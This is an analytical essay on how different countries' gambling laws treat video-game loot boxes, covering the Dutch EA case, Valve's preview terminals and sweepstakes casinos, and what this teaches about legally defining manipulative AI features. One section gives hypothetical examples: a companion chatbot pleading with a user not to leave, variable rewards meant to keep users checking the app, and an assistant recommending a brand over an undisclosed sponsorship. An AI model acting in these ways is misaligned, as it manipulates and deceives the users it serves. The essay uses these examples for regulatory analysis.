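# Legal definitions of manipulative AI features and what loot-box regulation teaches about writing them

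## Loot boxes and the legal question they raise for AI

A loot box is a video game feature that gives the player a randomly chosen virtual item, often for money. One example is the card pack in FIFA, the football series that Electronic Arts (EA) now sells as EA Sports FC. In the game's Ultimate Team mode, players build a squad from digital cards of real footballers, and they can buy packs of cards without knowing who is inside. *Experience of Legal Regulation of Lootboxes in Different Countries* (Pour, 2024) describes how neighbouring countries reached opposite legal conclusions about these packs. After examining FIFA and three other games, Belgium's Gaming Commission concluded in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling. The Dutch regulator penalised EA over the packs in 2019 and a district court upheld the penalty in 2020, but the country's highest administrative court overturned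 it in March 2022, treating the packs as part of a larger game of skill. In Britain, the packs stayed outside gambling law because the cards do not count as money or money's worth.

The product was the same on each side of the border, but the statutes were worded differently, and officials and judges read them differently. People who now want to restrict manipulation by AI products, such as chatbots that press lonely users to keep talking, face a similar drafting problem. They must define a practice that is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion and fun, and companies will read the definition closely and adjust their products to fit it.

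### From money to item

A player usually pays real money for a virtual currency, spends the currency on a box, waits while the game's software makes a random draw, and receives an item in the game account. The publisher sets the odds and normally sorts the items into tiers of rarity. Xiao (2023), in *Loot Box State of Play 2023*, notes that the common items are often close to useless because they are duplicates or weaker versions of things the player already owns. If the item a player wants turns up in 1% of boxes, it takes 100 boxes on average to get it, and about 37% of players will still not have it after buying 100.

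Many games, particularly on phones, have at least two virtual currencies, one that players earn by playing and another that they can buy. *Are Loot Boxes Gambling?* (Nielsen and Grabarczyk, 2018) compares the purchasable kind to casino tokens. Purchasable currency also makes prices harder to compare, since publishers give bonuses on bulk purchases, so two players may have paid different sums for the same thousand coins.

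Random rewards existed in games long before they became controversial. Monsters in Diablo (1996) dropped random treasure, and few players thought about the mechanism. According to Nielsen and Grabarczyk, games began to display the draw itself in about 2006 and 2007, with spinning wheels, shuffling cards and boxes that burst open. "Loot box" now refers to all of these, along with the character-summoning systems that players call gacha. Selling them is now a standard way for games to make money. Xiao reports that about 75% of the highest-grossing mobile games in Western markets sell them, and about 90% in East Asian markets.

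### Four types that differ in law

Nielsen and Grabarczyk reduce every such mechanism to a condition the player must meet, a random procedure and a reward. They then look at the two ends of the chain. A resource or reward is "embedded" if it has a price in the ordinary economy and "isolated" if it has none outside the game. Crossing the two distinctions gives four types:

- **Free to enter, reward not saleable.** The player kills a monster and keeps what it drops, as in the first two Diablo games.
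- **Free to enter, reward saleable.** Diablo 3 belonged here while it had an auction house where players could sell what they found.
- **Paid entry, reward not saleable.** Overwatch, Star Wars Battlefront II and FIFA 17 Ultimate Team are the authors' examples.
- **Paid entry, reward saleable.** In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, Team Fortress 2 and PUBG, players can sell what they win. A PUBG crate could cost as little as €1 and contain an item worth as much as €1,000.

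Nielsen and Grabarczyk count loot boxes as gambling only if players pay for them and can sell the rewards. They argue partly from chasing, the habit of betting more to win back losses. Someone who has spent a month's salary looking for Cristiano Ronaldo in FIFA packs may wrongly believe that his card is now due, but cannot believe that another pack will bring the salary back, because there is nowhere to sell the card. This is a real difference from roulette, but it does not show that people spend less or regret it less. Nielsen and Grabarczyk also find several of gambling's mental traps, such as the near miss, in games whose rewards nobody can sell.

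The boundary is also less firm than a list of game titles suggests. Players can sell an isolated reward on an outside auction site, which gives it a price even if the publisher did not intend one. The Dutch regulator argued similarly that the football cards had value because players could occasionally trade them. The classification does not predict what a court or regulator will do. It fits the British outcome well but the Belgian one badly, since Belgium's regulator condemned FIFA packs along with the boxes whose contents players could sell.

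### How an element-based test works

Most gambling laws use what lawyers could call an element-based test, a legal definition that applies only if every listed element is present. The usual elements are consideration (the player pays something), chance (the outcome is random) and a prize (the player can win something of value). For a FIFA pack, consideration is easy to show if the player paid with bought currency and much harder if the player earned the pack by winning matches. The draw is random, so chance is present. Whether a digital footballer is a prize depends on what the statute accepts as value.

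A loot box counts as gambling only if all three elements are present, so a box with two of them falls entirely outside the law. The publisher's obvious strategy is therefore to redesign the product just enough to remove one element while keeping its commercial effect.

The legal elements of gambling vary from country to country. Belgium's regulator looked for a game, a bet that can lead to profit or loss, and some role for chance, and the win did not have to be money. Before applying these elements, a court or regulator must choose the unit of assessment, meaning the single box or the whole game around it. Statutes often leave that choice open, and it decided the Dutch appeal.

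### What the gambling label brings with it

Once a product counts as gambling, its publisher faces licensing rules, age limits and criminal penalties. Under Dutch law, only a licence holder may offer a game of chance with a prize, so an unlicensed publisher is in breach from the first sale, even if its odds are fair. The age limit is 18 in both Britain and the Netherlands, which would cut off existing loot-box customers. Xiao cites surveys in which 23% of British 11- to 16-year-olds in 2019, and 24% in 2022, said they had bought a loot box. The Belgian regulator warned operators of up to five years in prison and fines of up to €800,000, and said the sentences could double where minors were involved.

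The gambling label can also have civil consequences. In Austria, players have sued to recover what they spent on loot boxes, arguing that the sales were illegal gambling. In *Loot box State of Play 2023*, a shorter survey under the same title for the trade site GamesIndustry.biz, Xiao (2023) found at least two cases in which a court agreed and ordered a refund, and others in which courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same boxes.

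None of these duties increases with the harm a particular box does. A publisher with one mild random feature faces the same licence requirement as an online casino, while a publisher with an aggressive feature has no duties under gambling law if the prizes can't be sold. A publisher's duties therefore depend heavily on whether its loot box counts as gambling, which may depend on one small fact, such as whether the game lets players trade items. Some governments have avoided this classification and imposed narrower duties, such as publishing the odds or raising the age rating.

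The dispute remains unresolved in the United States, where New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has sued Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, under state gambling law (PocketGamer.biz, *Games industry regulation tightens and transmedia insights*, 2026).

| Country | Outcome for paid loot boxes | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Illegal to sell, to adults or children | Since 2018 | Pour |
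| Netherlands | Penalty against EA overturned; generally outside gambling law | March 2022 | Pour; Xiao |
| United Kingdom | Outside gambling law; industry self-regulation | Late 2023 | Xiao |
| Austria | Conflicting civil judgments, some with refunds | Late 2023 | Xiao |
| Germany | Legal; age ratings must take them into account | Since January 2023 | Xiao |
| Australia | Legal; minimum rating of M (not recommended under 15) | From September 2024 | Xiao |
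| China | Legal; sellers must publish odds | Since May 2017 | Xiao |
| South Korea | Legal; sellers must publish odds | From March 2024 | Xiao |
| United States (New York) | Lawsuit against Valve | 2026 | PocketGamer.biz |

### Ways to draft a prohibition

Instead of an element-based test, legislatures can use a general clause or a blacklist. A general clause is a broad prohibition stated by effect or standard, such as unfairness, without naming any practice. It can cover practices that nobody foresaw when the law was passed, but someone has to prove in each case that the practice meets the standard, and a company may not know in advance whether its design is lawful. A blacklist names practices that are unlawful without proof of their effect in the particular case. It is quicker to enforce and makes clear to companies what is banned, but it may not cover a new practice that differs slightly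 from a listed one.

Legislators often combine a general prohibition with a list of banned practices. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection regulation that the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal takes this approach to dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Alongside the general prohibition, an annex lists practices banned in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. The Commission could add to the annex without reopening the law, which would partly address the problem of designers inventing new practices.

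Any of these forms can cover too much or too little, and Nielsen and Grabarczyk saw both dangers for loot boxes in 2018. A rule against random rewards in general would also cover the chance cards in Monopoly and the toys inside chocolate eggs. They point out that even a study of gambling and gaming recruited participants with the chance to win a $50 gift card. A rule against "loot boxes" would cover only rewards presented as boxes, and a developer could avoid it by replacing the box with a wheel by the next update.

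The proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with that second danger by describing the mechanism, which it calls "paid-for variable reward systems". Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that the term covers loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs, including Ultimate Team packs. It keeps two elements of the gambling test, payment and an uncertain outcome, but drops resale value, so the question that separated Belgium from Britain would not arise. Under the proposal, companies could still sell the boxes to adults, with the odds displayed and a way to switch the system off, but could not sell them to minors. There is already a dispute over whether the proposal covers too much. Two European games trade bodies read its test for products aimed at minors as covering every game with an age rating below 18.

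### What counts as a manipulative AI feature

A manipulative AI feature is, roughly, a part of an AI product's design or behaviour that gets users to stay, pay, disclose or believe something by bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons or serving them well. Legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another. For example, a companion chatbot, an AI system built to sustain a social or emotional relationship with its user, might plead with a user not to leave it alone when she types goodnight. A chat app might send an especially warm message or a new picture of the character at unpredictable moments so that people keep opening the app to check. An assistant asked for advice on mattresses might recommend a brand whose maker paid for the recommendation and not mention the payment.

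Only the chat app's surprises resemble a loot box. They have a condition, a random draw and a reward, but if the user pays nothing and can sell nothing, they fall well outside gambling law, like the treasure in Diablo. The plea and the hidden sponsorship involve no draw. Existing AI law may not fill the gap. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues in *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that the EU's AI Act captures only a narrow subset of dark patterns. A new rule would need its own elements, a general clause, or a list. Undisclosed sponsorship is easy to list. The plea is harder, because a rule against emotional appeals at the moment of leaving would miss the same appeal in a notification ten minutes later. It may also be harder to inspect. A publisher has to set a loot box's odds, but a chatbot may have learned to plead in training without any developer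 having written the plea, so there may be no line of code for an inspector to find.

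## Chance: when an outcome counts as random

Whether a loot box meets the chance element of gambling depends on how much chance the law requires and which activity the judges examine. Chance looks like the easiest of the three elements to prove, because the publisher's software makes the draw and the buyer can't affect it. But EA won the leading Dutch case by persuading judges to look for chance in the football game as a whole, and both Valve and EA have offered boxes that show their contents before the buyer pays.

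### How much chance the law requires

Most games mix chance with skill. In poker, the cards are random but players choose their bets. Gambling laws therefore need a threshold for how much chance a game must involve to count as gambling, and legislators have set very different ones.

Belgium sets about the lowest possible threshold for chance. Under its Gaming Act of 1999, a paid game can be a game of chance even if chance is only an accessory element in the course of play, the choice of winner or the size of the win. Britain's threshold is nearly as low. Under the Gambling Act 2005, a game that mixes chance and skill counts as a game of chance even if a player with superlative skill could eliminate the chance, with sport as the main exception. FIFA packs fell outside British gambling law because of the prize element, not because they lacked chance.

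In most states, a game is not gambling if skill primarily decides the result, according to *Loot Boxes* (Velzen, 2020), a study of how American gambling law applies to these purchases. Lawyers call this the dominant-factor test. New York, whose attorney general is suing Valve, has a lower threshold. Its Penal Law defines a contest of chance as one whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill also matters. Under this material-element test, chance may be the smaller influence, but a trace of it is not enough.

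The Dutch Betting and Gaming Act of 1964 uses a test similar to the dominant-factor test, but based on the players' influence. The Act prohibits anyone without a licence from letting people compete for prizes if chance determines the winners and the participants in general cannot exercise a predominant influence over the outcome. In a 1991 case about Golden Ten, a game similar to roulette, the Dutch Supreme Court applied "in general" by looking at how most players play in practice, so a few experts who can predict where the ball will land do not make it a game of skill.

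A FIFA pack on its own meets all of these thresholds, because opening it takes no skill. That is probably why Velzen found very few American cases in which chance was the deciding issue. In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of eight consolidated suits over rare baseball cards inserted at random into packs, but because the buyers had suffered no injury that the federal racketeering statute recognises. They had received the eight or ten cards they paid for. Velzen objects that a blackjack player also gets exactly what she bargained for. Publishing the odds does not remove chance. A California court held in 1990, in a case about a casino-style video game, that a player who can calculate the odds still cannot predict the result.

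The thresholds give different answers only when a court weighs chance against skill, which requires it to consider more than the loot box itself. The table applies each threshold to the chance element alone.

| Threshold | Where it applies | FIFA pack alone | Whole football game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance plays any part | Belgium | Met | Met |
| Chance matters to a material degree | New York | Met | Arguable |
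| Chance outweighs skill | Most US states | Met | Not met |
| Players in general lack predominant influence | Netherlands | Met | Not met |

### The Dutch order against Electronic Arts

In April 2018, the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, wrote to EA. It had just concluded that loot boxes with tradable contents broke the law, and it gave the company until 20 June to change its games. EA replied that it had done nothing unlawful, and in September it released FIFA 19 with the loot-box packs still in it. The regulator issued a formal order after three meetings and more than a year of letters.

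In that order, the Kansspelautoriteit (2019) treated the pack as a game in itself. Its inspectors opened packs in early 2019 and recorded that the player could not significantly influence what a pack contained. A player could buy and open a pack without playing a match, so the regulator saw no reason to consider the matches. Skill mattered only later, when the player fielded the footballers she had won. The regulator counted those footballers as prizes because players could sell them on the game's internal transfer market, and the inspectors calculated that some were worth hundreds of euros. EA had no licence, and Dutch law provided none for online loot boxes.

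EA answered that the packs were part of a game of skill and strategy. It quoted the regulator's own 2018 study, which had found that players generally intend to play a game of skill and not to gamble. It also asked for skill and chance to be weighed across the whole game, as the Supreme Court had done with poker. The regulator replied that the poker case was irrelevant because opening a pack involves no skill. In doing so, it assumed that opening a pack is a separate game, which was the point in dispute. Dealing cards in poker involves no skill either, and nobody treats the deal as a separate game.

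EA's argument about consistency was weaker. It accused the regulator of cherry-picking, because the regulator ignored the rest of FIFA when looking for chance but relied on the transfer market when looking for a prize. However, a prize can get its value from outside the game that awards it. A raffle for a car is still a raffle, even though the car's value depends on what car buyers would pay for it.

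EA pointed out that it disclosed the likelihood that a pack held a card of a given category or rating, and the regulator answered that the draw was still random. EA also reported that Dutch players had paid real money for only 8% of the packs they acquired in FIFA 19 up to mid-August 2019. The regulator considered this irrelevant because the Dutch prohibition does not require a stake, but the share of packs that players buy became central on appeal.

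The order gave EA three weeks to comply. After that, the American parent company and its Swiss subsidiary would each owe €250,000 for every week or part of a week, up to €5 million each. They would have reached the combined maximum of €10 million after 20 weeks. The penalty applied only to continued non-compliance after the deadline, not to past sales. The regulator said EA could comply by making the items untradable, letting players buy the footballers they wanted directly, or removing the packs.

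The District Court of The Hague sided with the regulator in October 2020. It accepted that the packs were a stand-alone game because players could obtain and open them apart from the matches, that the contents had economic value, and that players had no predominant influence over what they won.

### How the appeal turned on the unit of assessment

On 9 March 2022 the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, reversed that judgment. According to *FIFA 22 loot boxes no longer regarded as gambling in the Netherlands*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, a court must first ask whether obtaining or opening the box is a game of its own, and only then whether chance determines who wins a valuable prize. The judges answered the first question by looking at how the majority of players play, as EA had urged, citing Golden Ten.

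The evidence on that question favoured EA. Players earned most packs by playing, bought a smaller share with coins they could only earn in the game, and bought only a small portion with FIFA Points, which cost real money. They opened the packs inside Ultimate Team and used the contents to build teams for matches. The black market dealt mainly in whole accounts, not single packs or cards. The judges concluded that the packs added an element of chance to a game of skill. The regulator could assess the buying and opening of packs on its own only if it showed, with extensive reasons, that people were using them separately on a large scale, and it had not done so. It had also never argued that FIFA as a whole was a game of chance, so the judges struck down the order.

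The District Court and the Council of State applied the same statute to packs that worked in the same way, but disagreed about whether to assess the packs alone or the whole game. Because the Council of State assessed the whole game, it did not need to decide whether a digital footballer is a prize. Two days later, in SCL's *Loot boxes are NOT gambling under Dutch law* (2022), Xiao called this a "paradigm shift", because regulators and scholars had previously assessed the box by itself. Regulators of AI products must also choose whether a rule assesses one message or a relationship that lasts for months.

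The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested, because the judges accepted that a loot box could create a game of chance if it stood apart from the game around it. Counter-Strike would be harder for its publisher to defend than FIFA. Its weapon skins change how a gun looks without helping the player win, and players can sell them, so Valve could not easily argue that people open its boxes only to play matches. No Dutch court has decided that question. Xiao still expects nearly all loot boxes to be lawful under the ruling.

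### Criticism of the ruling and the case for it

The main published criticism is by Xiao and Declerck (2023), in *Paid Video Game Loot Boxes Are Not Gambling Under Dutch Gambling Regulation?* They argue that the Council of State based its reasoning on the packs that players earn and underplayed the importance of paid packs as a source of income. They also object to the majority test because, by design, it considers how most players behave and leaves out the small group of high spenders who are most at risk.

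This objection is stronger because the judges compared numbers of packs rather than sums of money. If players pay real money for 8% of packs, that 8% provides all of EA's direct income from packs. A publisher could lower the paid share by giving away more free packs. Its game would then look even more like a game of skill, although its heaviest spenders still bought as many packs as before.

A narrow unit does not always help the player, though. EA benefited in The Hague from a wide view of the product, but Sony, which sells FIFA packs through its console store, won in a Vienna court in November 2023 because of a narrow view of the spending. The judge noted that each box cost only about €6 and applied an exception for games that people play to pass the time and for small amounts. Xiao reports that a litigation funder backing such claims put the average claim at about €800 and the largest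 at about €85,000, so the spending looks small only if the court examines one purchase at a time.

There is still a good case for the Dutch ruling. The statute refers to what participants can do "in general", and the Supreme Court had already interpreted that to mean what most players can do. If regulators could judge any random moment in a game on its own, they could do the same with the shuffle in a card game or the treasure that a monster drops. The Council of State also left open that the regulator could win by proving that many players use the boxes separately from the game.

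The industry's own defence is less useful because it is about prizes, which were not the basis of the judges' decision. Video Games Europe's *Statement on the Dutch Council of State's decision* (2022), from the publishers' trade body, welcomed the judgment as consistent with the view of most European regulators that a loot box is not gambling if players use its contents only within the game and the publisher does not let them cash out.

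The ruling is probably a fair reading of a 1964 law, but it protects heavy spenders poorly. Xiao and Declerck ask Dutch legislators to consider whether they intended such a restrictive result. In June 2022, members of the Dutch House of Representatives filed a motion asking the government to consider a ban on loot boxes.

### Showing the contents before payment

While EA was defending its packs as part of a larger game, it and Valve were also working on a different answer to gambling law, that a buyer who knows what is in the box when she pays can hardly be betting on its contents.

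In September 2019, Valve began requiring Counter-Strike players in France to place a box in an "X-ray Scanner", which revealed the item inside, before they could open it. A player who disliked the item could decline to buy it, but could not scan another box until she had bought and opened that one. The French online gambling regulator had not asked for this change. In 2018 it had suggested that a company would be offering gambling only if it took an active part in turning the rewards into money. Xiao calls the scanner an attempt to get around the law, which is fair. Xiao also reads it as an admission that Valve's ordinary boxes are gambling elsewhere. That goes too far, since a company may change a product to reduce its legal risk without conceding that the old version was unlawful.

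EA had suggested much the same design to the Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, as a theoretical solution, and the regulator rejected it in the 2019 order. Under this design, the buyer sees what is in the first pack before deciding whether to buy it. If she declines, that pack remains the only one on offer. If she buys it, the game reveals a second pack, whose contents chance has again determined. The regulator concluded that each purchase therefore gives her a new chance of a prize, and that the design only postponed the game of chance. EA nevertheless added preview packs to FIFA 21 in June 2021, while its appeal was pending, with a timer that eventually replaced a pack the player had declined.

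The legal disagreement is again about whether to examine one purchase or a series of purchases. A court that examines a single purchase finds no chance, because the buyer knows the item and its price, but one that examines a series finds that the buyer is paying for unwanted items to reach the next draw.

### The cost of one wanted item

The preview changes little for a buyer who is set on one item. Suppose that a box costs €2 and has a 1% chance of holding the item, that every draw is independent, and that she keeps buying until she gets it. The probability that she needs more than *n* boxes is 0.99ⁿ. On average she needs 100 boxes, so her expected spending is €200.

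The amount such buyers pay varies widely around the average. About half finish within 69 boxes and pay no more than €138. The chance of not getting the item in 300 boxes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so about 5% pay more than €600. About 1% pay more than €916.

The seller could add a preview that reveals only the next box. The buyer sees the first box for free. In 99 cases out of 100 it does not hold the item she wants, so she pays €2 to clear it away and see the second box, and so on. If the item is in the 40th box, she buys 39 boxes that she knows she does not want and then the one that she does, for €80. She would spend the same amount without the preview, wherever the item turns up, so the expected spend is still €200 and about 5% of determined buyers still pay more than €600. The buyer now knows what is in the box she is buying, but the contents of the box after it are still left to chance.

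Other buyers do benefit from the preview. A person who wants only a good item at a fair price can look at one box, decline it and pay nothing. A determined buyer who gives up saves the price of the last box, because she has already seen that its contents are no use to her. The preview may also deter some people, because they would have to pay knowingly for things they do not want.

A free refresh makes a larger difference. If the game replaced a declined box once a day, a patient buyer in this example would wait 100 days on average and then pay €2. Few players may wait that long, especially in a football game with a new edition every year, and the publisher can still charge the rest to skip the wait. But the refresh lets players reach the next draw without paying, which Valve's scanner did not.

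### Five offers from an arms dealer

Valve went further in September 2025, when it added the Genesis Uplink Terminal to Counter-Strike 2. An ordinary weapon crate in that game needs a key that costs $2.50, and the buyer learns what she has won only after paying. With the terminal, she sees the item before she pays. PC Gamer reports that players receive a terminal as a weekly reward for playing and unseal it for free. A fictional arms dealer then offers a weapon skin at a stated price over a text chat. The player can buy it or refuse and see another, up to five in total. If she refuses all five, the terminal is used up and she gets nothing, according to the Counter-Strike news site Dust2.us.

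The offers come from a collection of 17 items, and Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that Valve sets each price according to current global demand. One player posted a screenshot of a rare rifle skin offered at just under $1,600. Notebookcheck interprets the terminal as an attempt to sidestep gambling laws in the Netherlands, Belgium and France by showing players the item before they pay.

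The terminal takes chance out of the payment better than the scanner does. The player doesn't have to buy an unwanted skin to see the next one, so she never pays for a draw. She buys a known item, and because its price follows demand, she has no chance of getting an expensive skin for little money. If each offer had a 1% chance of being the skin she wanted, a terminal's five offers would include it with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. With one terminal a week, that is about once every 20 weeks, and the wait would cost her nothing. A long run of bad luck could not cost her €600, but when the skin appeared she would face its full price, which could be higher.

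Chance still decides which skins appear and in what order, and the player must accept or refuse each offer without knowing the next. This pressures her to accept, because a refused skin may be the best of the five. The design resembles a hard sell more than a slot machine, and a gambling statute does little to regulate it. This is true even in Belgium, where any element of chance meets the chance requirement, because the player must still stake something on the game.

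A later version, the Dead Hand Terminal, weakens this defence. According to THESPIKE.GG, a site for players, it also makes five offers, with a rare sixth, and needs no key. But players can buy it on the Steam Community Market, Valve's own trading site, as well as earn it through weekly play. A player who buys one pays before she knows what the dealer will offer, and she loses the price of the terminal if she refuses every skin.

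## Consideration: what counts as paying

Consideration, which lawyers also call the stake, is whatever a player gives up for a chance to win. A player who buys one of Valve's Dead Hand Terminals on the Steam market has clearly given something up, while a player who receives the same terminal as a weekly reward has given only her time. Velzen starts from Black's Law Dictionary, which defines consideration as something that one party bargains for and receives from the other, such as an act or a promise, so it need not be money. Courts applying gambling law have usually required something closer to money, and companies have designed products around that difference.

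Gambling laws differ on whether a player must stake something. The Dutch prohibition does not require a stake, as the regulator told EA. In Britain, section 6 of the Gambling Act 2005 counts a person as gaming even if they risk losing nothing, but section 14 makes payment part of the definition of a lottery. Belgium's Gaming Act requires a stake but accepts any kind, and most American states require consideration. Giving boxes away is therefore a better defence in the United States than in the Netherlands or Britain, where gambling law could still apply to a free box with saleable contents.

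### Coins bought with money

Direct payment causes little argument, and a player who buys the key to one of Valve's weapon crates is still paying for a draw.

Virtual currency is harder, because the publisher can argue that the player bought coins at a fixed price, received what she paid for and staked no money. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Mason v. Machine Zone* (2017). Mia Mason had bought virtual gold in a mobile game, exchanged it for chips and spent them on a virtual casino wheel. She sued under a Maryland statute that lets gamblers recover their losses. The court held that she had lost no money at the wheel, because she had already exchanged her money for gold. But a casino customer also buys her chips at a fixed price. The difference is that the casino buys them back, which concerns what the player can take out rather than what she put in.

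Other laws count virtual coins as payment when the coins are tied to real money. New York's Penal Law defines gambling as staking "something of value", which includes any token that a person can exchange for money or property. Belgium's regulator condemned FIFA packs that players bought with FIFA Points. The definition in the Chinese Ministry of Culture's *Interim Administrative Measures for Internet Games* (2010) covered any exchange tool that players buy "directly or indirectly" with legal currency, so a publisher could not avoid the rules by making players buy one coin with another.

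### Coins earned by playing

Velzen doubts that coins earned by playing are consideration, because the publisher receives no direct payment when someone who already has the game keeps playing. One counter-argument is that longer play attracts livestream viewers, some of whom then buy the game, but he finds this tenuous.

Many games let players earn and buy the same coin, which makes it hard to tell whether a player paid for a particular box. Suppose a player has earned 900 coins and bought 100, and a box costs 100. If the game spends the bought coins first, she pays for the first box and gets the next nine free. If it spends the earned coins first, she gets nine free boxes and pays only for the tenth. The publisher usually sets this order, but a legislator could fix it or require separate balances. Many Japanese games already count paid and free currency separately, because Japan's Payment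 Services Act makes companies set money aside against prepaid balances.

### A free way to enter

American promoters have long avoided lottery law by offering a free alternative method of entry. In Velzen's example, the McDonald's Monopoly promotion, customers received game pieces with their food, but anyone could also get two by mailing in a stamped, self-addressed envelope.

Under the equal dignity rule, the promoter must announce the free route conspicuously and give free entrants the same deadline, prizes and number of possible entries as people who pay. Velzen thinks that a loot box available for either earned or real money could qualify, though when he wrote in 2020 the question seemed not to have reached a court. He also shows that it could easily fail, because some games reserve premium boxes for real money and others give bulk discounts only to people who pay. The requirement on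 the number of entries looks even harder to meet, because a player can buy 100 boxes in a minute but may need weeks to earn them.

Schedule 2 of Britain's Gambling Act, which governs lotteries, contains a similar exception. People must be able to enter by ordinary letter instead of paying, or by another method that is no more expensive and no less convenient than paying. The organiser must publicise this choice and treat paying and non-paying entrants alike when allocating prizes. Earning a loot box through hours of matches would probably be too inconvenient to qualify.

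### Free boxes with Overwatch credits

China made the clearest attempt to remove payment from loot boxes, restricting paid draws years before it required publishers to disclose the odds. The 2010 Measures prohibited in-game lotteries that would induce players to spend renminbi or virtual currency, according to Mondaq's *China's Ministry of Culture Issues Comprehensive Regulation on Online Games*. KOCCA's *글로벌 게임산업 Trend* (2010), a bulletin from South Korea's content agency, describes an early dispute over NetDragon's Eudemons Online, whose players entered random draws with a currency they had bought. After the ministry objected, NetDragon and companies running similar events began talks with it about changes.

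China's Ministry of Culture released a single Notice on 5 December 2016, which took effect on 1 May 2017, though some accounts refer to rules of 2016 and 2017. According to a law firm's summary, Broad & Bright's *China Ministry Of Culture Released New Regulation On Online Game Operation* (2017), companies could not require or encourage players to spend real money or virtual currency to take part in a random draw. They also had to offer the same items by some other means, such as direct purchase. To prevent one form of evasion, the ministry treated an item as virtual currency if players could buy it and then convert it into other items.

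In June 2017 Blizzard, the maker of Overwatch, announced that Chinese players would buy credits instead of loot boxes and receive the boxes as a gift. Credits are the in-game currency for choosing cosmetic items directly. *Overwatch China changes loot box purchases to dodge gambling laws* (Blizzard Watch, 2017) includes a translated price list. The last column below shows the price per box if the credits are counted as worth nothing.

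| Price | Credits sold | Boxes given free | Price per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¥12 | 5 | 2 | ¥6.00 |
| ¥30 | 15 | 5 | ¥6.00 |
| ¥60 | 30 | 11 | ¥5.45 |
| ¥120 | 60 | 24 | ¥5.00 |
| ¥238 | 120 | 50 | ¥4.76 |

The credit purchase was nominal. Five credits covered about a fifth of the price of a spray, the cheapest item in the game. TechRaptor calculated that a player would have to spend more than $280 on bundles to get enough credits for one Legendary skin. Eight of the largest bundles cost ¥1,904 and came with 400 free boxes, but their 960 credits were slightly too few for the skin. Outside China, Blizzard sold boxes in the same quantities that came free with the bundles (2, 5, 11, 24 and 50).

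GamesIndustry.biz's *Blizzard avoids China's loot laws by selling Overwatch in-game currency* linked the change to the duty to publish odds. That duty cannot be the whole explanation, because it applied to the draw itself and Blizzard had already complied. Game Developer pointed to the ban on selling boxes directly, which fits the design much better. Selling credits also let players buy the same cosmetics without a draw, as the Notice required, although at a price few would pay.

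Whether the bundle was lawful depends on how strictly one reads the word "directly". A player who spends ¥238 on credits worth almost nothing has surely been encouraged to pay for 50 boxes, and going by Broad & Bright's summary, that looks like a breach. But 许, 何 and colleagues (2023), in *万流归海 新章重塑*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, describe both the 2010 and the 2016 rules as aimed at players who put money or virtual currency *directly* into a draw. They write that most Chinese games ran their draws on virtual items or points because neither rule expressly covered other ways of entering. Blizzard's bundle was therefore one version of a common industry practice.

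Both rules lapsed in July and August 2019, after a government reorganisation had moved responsibility for games to another agency. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found that 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China contained paid loot boxes in June 2020. The rules had already lapsed by then, so the count cannot show how well the ban had worked. A draft regulation of December 2023 would instead have barred companies from using draws to induce excessive spending, whatever the form of payment, and from offering random draws to minors at all.

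### Casinos with two currencies

American sweepstakes casinos combine the Overwatch bundle with the free entry of the McDonald's promotion. Their websites offer slot machines and card games in two currencies. The operator sells Gold Coins, which players can never cash in, and adds Sweeps Coins to each purchase as a gift. Players can bet Sweeps Coins on the same games and redeem their winnings for money, usually at a dollar a coin. They can also get a few Sweeps Coins without paying, by logging in each day or mailing a written request. Operators argue that customers pay for the Gold Coins and that nobody has to pay for a chance at the cash.

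Here the prize is not in dispute, so the defence depends almost entirely on consideration. Several states changed the law in 2025 instead of waiting for courts to settle the question. Montana extended its ban on internet gambling to sites that take bets and pay out in any form of currency. Connecticut and New Jersey passed bans by August. California's AB 831, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, explicitly covers the two-currency system and both direct and indirect consideration. It carries fines of up to $25,000 and up to a year in jail, and applies to payment processors and suppliers that knowingly support the games. In December 2025, New York banned online games that use two currencies, offer prizes and simulate casino play.

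New York's definition is precise enough to exclude ordinary store promotions, but it is another element-based test, so an operator that managed to run its casino on one currency could argue that the definition no longer applies. Montana's phrase is harder to design around, but "any form of currency" makes it less clear whether the law covers games whose coins never leave the game.

### Advertisements, time and personal data

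Many mobile games offer a free draw to a player who watches an advertisement, often for about 30 seconds. The player spends no money, but the advertiser pays the publisher for the viewing. The case for consideration is therefore stronger here than it is for earned coins.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *FCC v. American Broadcasting Co.* (1954), which involved radio and television giveaway shows that telephoned people and offered them prizes. The regulator argued that the audience paid by listening, because larger audiences increased advertising revenue. The Court refused to treat listening at home as consideration, and said that making such shows a crime would be "stretching the statute to the breaking point". A publisher that gives a box for watching an advertisement would rely on this case, but the case concerns a federal broadcasting statute and does not bind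 state courts applying their own gambling laws.

State courts have sometimes ruled the other way. Safeway, a supermarket chain, ran a game called Bonus Bingo that customers could play without buying anything. In 1969 the Supreme Court of Washington held that it was a lottery, because the customers' time and effort in visiting the stores benefited Safeway. Wisconsin had already rejected this reading in 1965, when it amended its constitution to say that watching a broadcast, filling in a coupon or visiting a shop is not consideration.

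Whether personal data counts as payment has received less attention. Britain's Gambling Commission does not usually treat a request for an entrant's details as payment, but under its guidance on free draws, a demand for large amounts of data, for instance to sell to other companies, might count. Outside gambling, EU contract law has gone further. Since 2022, the Digital Content Directive has given consumers rights over faulty apps and online services even if they supplied personal data instead of paying.

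### How far to widen the idea of payment

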